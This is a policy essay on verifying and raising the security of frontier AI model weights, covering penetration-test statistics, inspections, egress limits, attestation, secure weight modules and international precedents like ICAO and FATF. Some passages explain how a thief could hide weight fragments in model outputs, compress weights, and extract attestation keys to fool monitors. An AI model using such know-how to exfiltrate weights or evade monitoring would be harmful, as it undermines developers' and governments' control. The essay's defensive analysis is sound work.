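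An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. To bring the upper bound on the chance per attempt down to 1%, testers would have to fail about 300 times in a row, and serious attempts take skilled people a lot of time.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the thief will behave like the testers. A single team tends to reuse its favourite methods. If the 30 attempts were variations on five approaches, and all variations on the same approach would succeed or fail together, the developer has passed only five tests and the upper bound is 45%.

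A real thief can also choose when to attack. Imagine that a developer's defences fail on 18 days a year, perhaps while it moves equipment between data centres, and that any competent attempt succeeds on those days and none succeeds on the others. The average success rate is 5%, well within the bound. Testers who try on 30 random days have a 21% chance of missing every weak day, but a thief who knows the date of the move will wait for it and get the weights. The start-up that broke into Anthropic's office systems in October claimed to have reached internal messages, where an intruder would look for such a date.

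Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their tenth attempt may be much better than their first. And the developer's defences keep changing, so a clean record from before the last big change to its systems covers defences that no longer exist.

The testers may be less capable than the attackers they imitate. Gekker and colleagues write that companies can buy tests that imitate well-organised criminals and some leading cyber institutions, but that no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states. A commercial team also can't blackmail an engineer or threaten her family. To compensate, Gekker and colleagues suggest giving the testers a head start, such as an employee's password, entry to the building, or the network access a state might gain through an unknown software flaw. The test then shows whether the inner defences hold after the outer ones have failed. They also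 recommend that governments run some tests, because governments know more about how real attackers work.

These changes would make the tests more realistic, but they would also make the testers' notes more dangerous. A full report from a team that started with a staff password and a map of the network would be a very good guide for a thief. Developers will want testers from their own country, so a foreign government would have to trust that the testers were competent and that nobody left a successful attack out of the count. Registering each test with a third party before it begins would help reveal omissions, but it wouldn't show whether the testers were competent.

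### Fewer places to guard

A developer can make checking easier by promising simpler security arrangements. It could keep its most dangerous weights at a few declared sites and limit how much data leaves those sites. Inspectors could then count the cables, watch engineers install the equipment that enforces the limit, and set up cameras. They would learn little about the software that protects the weights.

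*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the study that MIRI summarised, says that physical inspections could begin immediately if the host grants access. Scher and Thiergart also see promise in keeping a model's weights inside one data centre with strong security and monitoring that data centre closely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Remote video inspection of data centres, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes as relatively established, could fill some of the gaps. The same paper suggests that states could use the enforcement of chip export rules as a trial for later agreements on AI.

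Inspectors would still learn the sites' locations and layouts, which would be useful to a saboteur. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces in particular to resist disclosing the locations of chips they depend on.

Limits on outgoing data are also hard to set. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a company that serves a model to customers must often let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out. An intruder who controls one of its servers could hide small pieces of the weights in otherwise normal answers. Compression would make the theft faster. If a thief who would need 347 days to copy a model first compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, the theft would take about 35 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends limiting both the total amount of data that leaves the data centre and the amount that passes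 between machines inside it.

The developer can look for data hidden in a model's answers by rerunning some of the customers' requests on a machine it trusts and comparing the results. Machines that haven't been tampered with also sometimes disagree, because of tiny numerical differences in their calculations, and a patient thief can disguise hidden data as these differences. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak signs of tampering over many answers instead of raising an alarm at each one. Their method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring lasts, as long as untampered traffic continues to behave as it did during calibration. They tested it on four models, against one simple attack and one designed to stay hidden.

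This work is promising, and one of the three authors is at Anthropic, so a frontier developer may well try it. But it is a tool for the developer, and a foreign government couldn't use it independently because the trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights.

Monitoring the connection between the data centre and the outside world may suit rivals better. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. Washington and Beijing would have trouble agreeing on a chip maker, so this could matter a good deal if it works outside the laboratory.

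None of this shows that the declared sites are the only ones. Companies usually run the models they sell to the public in many data centres, some owned by other firms, so the promise is most realistic for models that only a few people are allowed to use. Even then, cameras and cable checks would miss an old backup in an undeclared building.

### Signed statements from hardware

Some chips support attestation, which means they can use a secret key to sign a statement about the software they are running. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the reported software with an approved version. If both checks pass, a genuine chip appears to be running the approved software.

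Attestation is most useful together with confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted while they are in use. The owner of the weights can then withhold the decryption key until the receiving machine proves that it is in the right state. This reveals almost nothing else about the developer's defences, so in principle it comes closest to resolving the dilemma. Someone still has to examine the approved software, though, because a flawed program can pass attestation as easily as a sound one.

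The main cloud companies and chip makers already sell this technology. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it to run large models. They also find that there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use, that chips from different makers have no common standard for attestation, and that much more work has been done on running models than on training them.

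In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, under which weights stay encrypted until the receiving hardware meets conditions their owner has set. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the public demonstration runs as an ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 checks test the logic, not the security of any chip. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but outsiders can't confirm this by running the demonstration.

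Pogorelec also points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the chip made it or a thief made it with a key taken from the chip. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted attestation keys from machines to which they had physical access. The need for physical access is reassuring for a company worried about remote hackers, but it is the main problem between governments, because the host state can enter any data centre on its territory.

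The two sides would also need to trust whoever made the chips. Today the manufacturer usually controls the keys, so China would have to rely on an American company, or the United States on a Chinese one. Inspecting the chips would not remove the need for this trust because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module, a sealed unit that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. It would accept requests and return answers, but would have no command for reading the weights out. If sensors in its casing detected tampering, it would erase its secrets. An ordinary protected server depends on dozens of components, any of which might let an attacker in, but the module would be simple enough that engineers might be able to prove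 important security properties mathematically. Two states could inspect the design together and then worry much less about the security of the building around it.

No such module exists yet. Leading firms estimate that casings able to resist a state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the full module is probably several years from being ready for use. It would have to run large models with little slowdown, and the suggested target is under 10%. It also wouldn't stop distillation, which Gekker and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem for many uses of AI.

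### How soon, and in what combination?

The main studies mostly agree about what is ready. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research, although inspectors with enough access could often do the same job in the meantime. Harack and colleagues, who are a little more optimistic, think engineers could build and install monitoring devices outside the AI chips after perhaps only several months of focused effort, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. The most demanding agreements would need at least a year, and perhaps a few years, of serious preparation before full checks could begin.

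These estimates date from 2024 and 2025 and describe what is possible if governments decide to pay for it. The newer proposals for monitoring outgoing data add useful parts, but they are still research papers. Two governments that wanted to check each other's weight security next spring would have to rely mainly on auditors, inspectors and employees.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, recommends using several methods at once and describes six layers. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting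 a broken promise, the chance that at least one would detect it is 87.5%.

The layers help only if they apply to the same parts of an agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will break whichever part of an agreement it is least likely to be caught breaking. If inspectors watch the main data centre closely and the backup store hardly at all, a developer that wants to save money will neglect the backup store, so the weakest-link problem also arises within a single agreement.

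Baker and colleagues designed their layers for rules on how companies train and use models, and say the layers do not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity. But some would work quite well for security. Employees can easily tell whether a company follows a security rule that affects their daily work. If a developer claims that nobody can copy the weights without three approvals, dozens of engineers may know whether this is true. A protected way for them to report a lie would cost little and reveal no technical detail, though it would work less well in a country where a whistleblower might go to prison for talking to foreigners.

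### What no check can show

Dozens of people may witness a broken security rule, but a theft by an insider may be known only to the engineer who copies the weights and the person who pays for them. No current method can show that a developer's staff includes no such engineer. Vetting can uncover debts and foreign contacts, and interviews can catch some lies, but someone who passed both last year may have been offered a bribe since. A foreign government can check that a developer requires several people to approve each copy, but the check would not reveal whether one of them works for someone else.

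An inspection also cannot reveal whether someone copied the model's weights before the inspection began. Cameras record only what happens after they are installed, attestation describes a machine's current state, and a cryptographic commitment protects only the records a developer kept. For a new model, a developer could reduce this doubt by putting every protection in place before training starts, so that the weights are never unprotected. It is too late to do this for an existing model, which may get an excellent inspection report even though a thief already has a copy.

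The host government is the hardest case because it may not need to steal the weights. It decides which buildings inspectors may enter, has physical access to the chips that sign the attestations, and writes the laws under which a whistleblower would be tried. A foreign government that receives a good report on a rival's developer can reasonably worry less about criminals, but it should plan as if the rival's intelligence service can use the model whenever it wants.

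## How could the least secure developers be brought up to a common standard?

An inspection can show that a developer guards its model weights badly, but somebody still has to fix the problem. Anyone can read RAND's 262 controls for SL3, so developers have instructions. A developer that doesn't follow them may lack money, skilled staff, or a strong reason to spend more on security.

### Why a standard may not be enough

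Few frontier developers should lack the money for security, since they can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. A small cloud provider that hosts a copy of someone else's model is more likely to lack it. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, because many of the people who know how to keep out an intelligence service have worked for one. A developer in a small country may find nobody with these skills to hire.

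Even a rich and competent developer may decide that better security isn't worth the cost, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose reaching SL3 would cost a developer $40 million and prevent $15 million of its own expected losses (invented figures). Other governments could make up the $25 million difference with a grant, or they could threaten to cut the developer off from something worth more than that. If it makes only $10 million a year from foreign customers, the threat of losing them for a year would have to be combined with a $15 million grant. If there is only an even chance that anyone would notice its poor security, the threat is worth half as much and the grant has to be $20 million.

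Help therefore works better for a developer that wants to improve but lacks the means, and pressure works better for one that is able to improve but unwilling. A government that confuses the two kinds of developer will either waste its money or punish a developer for something the developer cannot change.

### Paying to secure another country's weapons

The best-known assistance programme is Cooperative Threat Reduction, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar started it in 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart and nobody could be sure who would guard its arsenal. Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited, and the programme later helped deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. A parallel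 programme at the US Energy Department installed fences, sensors and better accounting systems at sites that held plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

Russia was reluctant to let Americans into its most sensitive buildings, and in 2001 Congress's auditors found that this was still delaying work on several hundred tonnes of nuclear material. Some members of Congress also complained that every dollar the United States spent on Russian security freed a dollar for new Russian missiles. As relations worsened, Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear material after 2014. The Americans could then no longer see whether anyone was maintaining the remaining fences and sensors.

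The programme was a great success on the whole, but it suited a government that could barely pay its own guards. Alibaba and Tencent can afford security staff, and the Chinese government can afford to help them. It is hard to imagine Congress paying for the companies' defences, or Beijing letting American contractors install them.

Help would suit smaller developers better, along with data centres in poorer countries that hold copies of a foreign company's model. The company that owns the model has a commercial reason to pay for the data centre's help. For smaller developers, states could contribute to a common fund, as they do for the IAEA's nuclear security work. However, donors can stop contributing whenever they lose interest, and security staff need to be paid every year.

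A developer that applies for help admits that its security is poor, so applications would have to be confidential. Otherwise, the developers most in need would have good reason not to apply.

### Should Washington protect its own developers?

The most dangerous closed models are American, so the most useful help may be what the US government gives its own companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to them as a business decision. This is persuasive where the thief is a foreign intelligence service, because nobody expects other private companies to defeat one alone.

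The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that companies can't, on their own, protect the models they use internally before release. IAPS's *After Mythos* calls for the most advanced systems to have protection that matches the risk to national security. The think tank IFP has proposed a national "sprint" to reach SL5, with work on hardware, software, staff and buildings.

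These papers all focus mainly on keeping America's lead, but other countries would benefit too, since a criminal who can't steal an American model can't use it against them. A foreign government should still ask whether companies that receive the help must improve their security in return. If Washington pays for defences that a rich company would have bought anyway, it spends taxpayers' money without making anyone safer.

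Congress could require companies to fix their weight security before they train more powerful models, as Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He lists this among the measures with support in both parties, some of which he thinks might win 70 or more votes in the Senate. That would matter because President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Wiblin also says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing American weights. No such theft is publicly confirmed, but many members of Congress may find it plausible enough to act on.

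### Certifying countries instead of companies

Governments that can't offer help, or whose offers go unanswered, could shut out countries that neglect security. In 2023, researchers developed a detailed version of this idea, called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would check whether each state oversees its AI developers properly and certify the state as a whole. Companies would still answer only to their own government.

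Certified states would then ban imports of goods made with AI from states that had failed certification. They could also refuse to sell those states essential supplies, such as specialised chips. A state might have to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate.

Applied to weight security, this arrangement would let international inspectors concentrate on national regulators, and they would need to see less of any company's defences. It would also give each state a reason to find its least secure developer and fix that developer's defences, because a failure there could shut every exporter in the country out of foreign markets.

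The ban on goods now looks impractical. So many companies use AI for design, programming and paperwork that a customs officer could hardly tell which goods were made without it. A ban on trading AI services and chips with uncertified states would be much easier to enforce. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it has the same military gap as the nuclear arrangements.

### Aviation: good standards, uneven results

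The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that more than 50 countries agreed to create at a conference in Chicago in 1944. As [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recounts, the United States wanted open competition, while Britain feared that American airlines would monopolise air travel. They never settled this dispute, and left landing rights to deals between pairs of countries. But they agreed on technical standards, which national regulators still implement.

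Since 1999, ICAO has regularly audited how well states oversee aviation safety. Nearly every government supports this system, but states still meet only about 70% of the requirements on average, and some meet less than a third.

ICAO can't ground an airline, so much of the pressure comes from large markets. The US aviation regulator rates its foreign counterparts against ICAO's standards, and if a country fails, its airlines can't add flights to the United States. Mexico failed in May 2021 and recovered its rating in September 2023. Thailand failed in 2015, after ICAO had raised a serious concern. The Thai government replaced its regulator and hired British experts to help recertify its airlines. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the US rating didn't recover until 2025. Pressure gave Thailand a reason to act, and outside help supplied the skills it needed.

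ICAO's separate audits of airport and airline security, which began in 2002, are closer to what AI developers need. ICAO keeps the details confidential, but if auditors find a significant security concern and the state doesn't resolve it in time, ICAO tells the other member states that the concern exists. Governments could copy this system almost unchanged to audit the security of model weights.

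Airlines have a legal way around a ban that would not be safe for AI. The European Union may let a banned airline keep its routes by leasing aircraft and crew from an approved airline, so passengers are as safe as on any other approved flight. A developer in an uncertified country might offer its model through an approved foreign partner, but the original could still be stolen from the developer's badly guarded servers.

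### Banking: fast laws, slower practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, relies more openly on exclusion. Experts from other countries assess each state. A state with serious gaps in its controls agrees to an action plan, and FATF puts it on a public "grey list" until the state has carried out the plan. A shorter "black list" names states that others should take protective measures against. Banks then become more careful with clients from listed countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

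Pressure on that scale changes laws much more than it changes practice. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the states it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% a decade earlier. Pakistan left the grey list that year, after four years and 34 tasks. But in the same report, FATF found that most countries still had trouble making their rules effective. This is likely when a government's main aim is to leave the list rather than to catch criminals. An AI security list would probably also lead to many new regulations before many data centres became secure.

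FATF may also treat powerful states more leniently. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the country never appeared on the grey list. Blacklisting has not stopped North Korea from laundering stolen money, since the country has little legitimate banking business left to lose.

The same two problems would arise with AI. The first would be worse because almost all frontier developers are in the United States and China, and a certification body that couldn't fail either country would be of little use. Both countries could also ignore a bad result. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for AI, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

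LaForge and Orr suggest that other countries, such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members, could still apply pressure together by opening their combined markets only to developers that accept pre-release testing and independent audits (commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). An SL3 audit could be one of the conditions. The EU could build on its existing legal duty of adequate cybersecurity.

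A government that bans the best models deprives its own companies and network defenders of them. The threat of a ban is therefore most believable against a developer whose customers could easily switch to a competitor, so it would work better on a second-rank company than on OpenAI.

### Security terms for chips

A supplier can set terms for a single buyer without waiting for an international organisation, as the United States has done with AI chips. In 2024, the Emirati company G42 agreed to security assurances and reportedly began removing Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, provided that both met strict security and reporting requirements.

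These deals show that a buyer will accept intrusive terms if it wants the chips badly enough. They are weaker evidence that the terms work, because the Commerce Department did not publish the terms in detail and outsiders can't tell whether the companies are keeping them. The terms also had to stop the buyer from passing chips to China, which is a different aim from protecting model weights from theft.

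A seller loses much of its influence over a buyer once it delivers the chips, because the buyer can use them for years. The seller can keep some of that influence by spreading deliveries over time and checking security before each one. For example, a buyer that has received 10,000 of 35,000 chips still has a reason to admit inspectors, because it needs to pass their checks to receive the other 25,000.

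Conditions on chip sales are least useful for influencing the developers that worry Washington most. The United States already denies Chinese companies its best chips, so it can't threaten to withhold them. It could offer to sell some in return for better security, but this would help a rival train stronger models. Smuggling also weakens the offer. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in the previous year.

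### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In mid-June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department tried to control access to the model itself by placing it under export controls. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* explains that the restriction at first applied only to non-Americans, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. This was probably because a developer can see which country a customer connects from but not the customer's citizenship, and many American companies employ foreigners.

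Fable and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, were therefore unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic had changed Fable's safety protections, and customers regained access the next day.

The directive was a poor way to raise security standards abroad because foreign governments could do nothing to satisfy it. Thailand knew which faults it had to correct, and Pakistan had a list of 34 tasks, but a hospital in Nairobi that lost Fable in June had broken no rule and could only wait. Even the developer had little guidance. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official who worked on the administration's AI strategy, complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get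 such a model approved.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) notes that in the autumn the administration still had not published its framework for access to advanced models, so it was unclear whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. A government can't earn access by improving its security if it doesn't know whether anyone will grant that access.

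The episode still showed that the US government can cut off foreign users of an American model within days. A better version might give a country's network defenders early access to restricted models once its data centres pass an SL3 audit. Many governments would want that access, and the United States would give up less by granting it than by handing over chips.

The Atlantic Council criticises controls that rely on naming countries and companies. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parents as likely to have ties to the Chinese military, but AI export rules did not cover their subsidiaries, so the sales were legal.

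Spyware makers have used the same method for years. Dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control spyware exports, and sellers responded by setting up companies where the rules were weaker. QuaDream, an Israeli firm, reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel. The Atlantic Council recommends keeping export controls but applying them to whole chains of resellers, finding out who ultimately owns each customer, and tracking the people involved as well as the company names. This is sensible, but many governments have failed to establish true ownership under FATF's rules, even after decades of trying.

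A frontier developer would be harder to relocate than a spyware firm because it needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. But it could move a copy of its weights in hours, so security rules should apply wherever a copy is held, regardless of where the developer is based.

### Who would set the rules and enforce them?

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes security rules work inside one country. It covers seven American regimes, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identifies four essential elements: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. When one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and gaps in security are more common.

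The international precedents can be compared in the same way.

| Precedent | In charge | Requirements | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | The US government and the host state | Agreed project by project | American visits, where the host allowed them | The United States could stop paying |
| Aviation audits | ICAO | Published standards | International auditors | Warnings; restrictions by large markets |
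| Anti-money-laundering lists | FATF | Published standards and individual action plans | Assessors from other states | Listing, which makes banks wary |
| Gulf chip deals | US Commerce Department | Mostly unpublished | The same department | No further chips |
| June 2026 directive | US Commerce Department | None that a foreign state could meet | None of foreign states | Loss of access |

The June directive had the most immediate enforcement and the least clear requirements. Aviation and banking best balance enforcement with clear requirements, but both systems took decades to mature.

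Mitch and colleagues compare four options for the United States. They rate rules enforced by a government agency highest for security and compliance, since the agency could inspect every high-risk developer, try to break into its systems and suspend its operations. This option would also burden industry the most. Requiring good security only of companies that sell to the federal government comes second, followed by an industry-run certificate and then voluntary cooperation. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, but they fit the record so far: after years of voluntary promises, leading companies still have gaps at SL3. All seven regimes operate under American law, and no comparable authority exists above national governments.

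Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes combining certification with controls on chip imports. An International AI Agency would monitor how states regulate frontier developers, including how well the developers protect their weights. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a state without a certified regulatory system couldn't import advanced chips. A registry would give each chip an identity, and auditors would check that a random sample of chips were where they should be.

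Belfield's best argument is that very few companies can make the necessary equipment. Each type of dual-use nuclear equipment that exporting states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in producing AI chips depend on one to three companies. He acknowledges that the plan assumes frontier training will keep needing more computing power, and that building the institutions may take decades. The plan also gives Chinese developers another reason to switch to Huawei's chips, which the agreement couldn't withhold.

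A treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would act on developers more directly. Auditors would examine the models, information security and management of any developer whose training runs exceed a set amount of computation. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Unlike a chip ban, a pause would affect a careless developer that already has all the chips it needs. But the United States and China would have to let a foreign body stop their leading companies, and neither seems at all likely to agree to that soon.

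[Re]Group Playbook favors an ICAO for AI, which would set common technical rules and leave export controls and access to computing to smaller groups of states. This is the least ambitious of the three designs and the easiest to start. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A short list of security controls could be one of the framework's first technical annexes.

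*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. Security rules have a better chance than more ambitious plans to restrict AI development, because a state that accepts the rules can keep its models and only has to guard them.

### What to agree before a theft

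Even if every developer reached SL3, some thefts would probably succeed. A prompt warning gives other governments a few days' head start, which they will use better if they have already agreed what each will do.

If someone steals a model that finds software flaws, the most urgent task is to give defenders an equally good tool. The developer should let software makers and network defenders in other countries use its own copy to find the flaws before the thief does. Governments would need to approve this beforehand. If Washington reacted to a theft as it did to Fable's release, by cutting off foreigners, most of the potential victims would lose access to a model the thief still had.

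States could also agree to search for stolen copies. A thief without a data centre may try to rent chips, so cloud companies could look for files that match the stolen weights. Changing a single number would defeat an exact match, so they would do better to look also for new customers who suddenly run a very large model of unknown origin. Governments would have to decide how far to let cloud companies examine customers' work.

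Searching for a stolen model is of little use once a copy reaches the public internet. In March 2023, about a week after Meta gave selected researchers access to its first Llama model, someone put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but they spread anyway. Hosting companies should still delete a stolen model within hours, because every day of delay helps less skilled criminals. But once a copy has been public, governments should assume that anyone may have it.

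Rival states also need rules for when they suspect each other. They might set up the emergency lines that Chan recommends, and promise to share some evidence before they retaliate. They might also promise that their intelligence agencies will not use or pass on a stolen model. Nobody could verify that last promise, though a leak traceable to an agency would at least be very embarrassing.

Penalties for developers that lose their model weights should be set carefully, because harsh ones encourage developers to hide thefts. Suppose that reporting a theft would cost a developer $200 million in fines and lost business, and that a concealed theft has a 20% chance of being discovered. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $1 billion to make reporting cheaper. If legal protection for honest reporting cut the cost of reporting to $50 million, a penalty above $250 million would be enough.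 In aviation, according to [Re]Group Playbook, pilots and airlines can similarly report their mistakes without fear that the reports will be used against them in court, but regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

The same applies to countries. If a state automatically lost its certification whenever a model was stolen from one of its developers, its government would have a strong reason to hide the theft. A state should instead lose certification for hiding a theft or failing to fix the weakness that allowed it.

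### Would the rules protect today's leaders?

Security rules cost small companies proportionately more. If SL3 cost every developer $40 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on security, while one with $100 million would spend 40%. Lawfare warns that a complex licensing system could keep a few powerful companies dominant. Those companies may therefore welcome strict rules.

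Mitch and colleagues recommend matching the requirements to a developer's risk and its means. Matching them to risk is sound, since a start-up whose model can't do much harm doesn't need SL3. Matching them to means is riskier, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when stolen from a poor developer as from a rich one. A small company with such a model would do better to rent space in a secure data centre, perhaps with public money. Several developers could share one, though a single break-in might then expose all their models.

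Poorer countries have a broader complaint. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that governments in the Global South see the risks of AI differently from the few countries that lead its development. Making chips the reward for compliance would give these governments even more reason to see a standard written in Washington and Beijing as a way to keep the technology from them. Mint adds that the American government made clear during the June episode that its own citizens come first.

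A developer can escape any rule about guarding secret model weights by publishing them, so a common standard would also need to limit which dangerous models a developer may publish. But many poorer countries get advanced AI through freely published models, and they would bear much of the burden of this limit. They would have little reason to agree unless the leading states offered them something in return, such as guaranteed access to advanced models for their network defenders and the same prompt warning of a theft that the leading states give each other.
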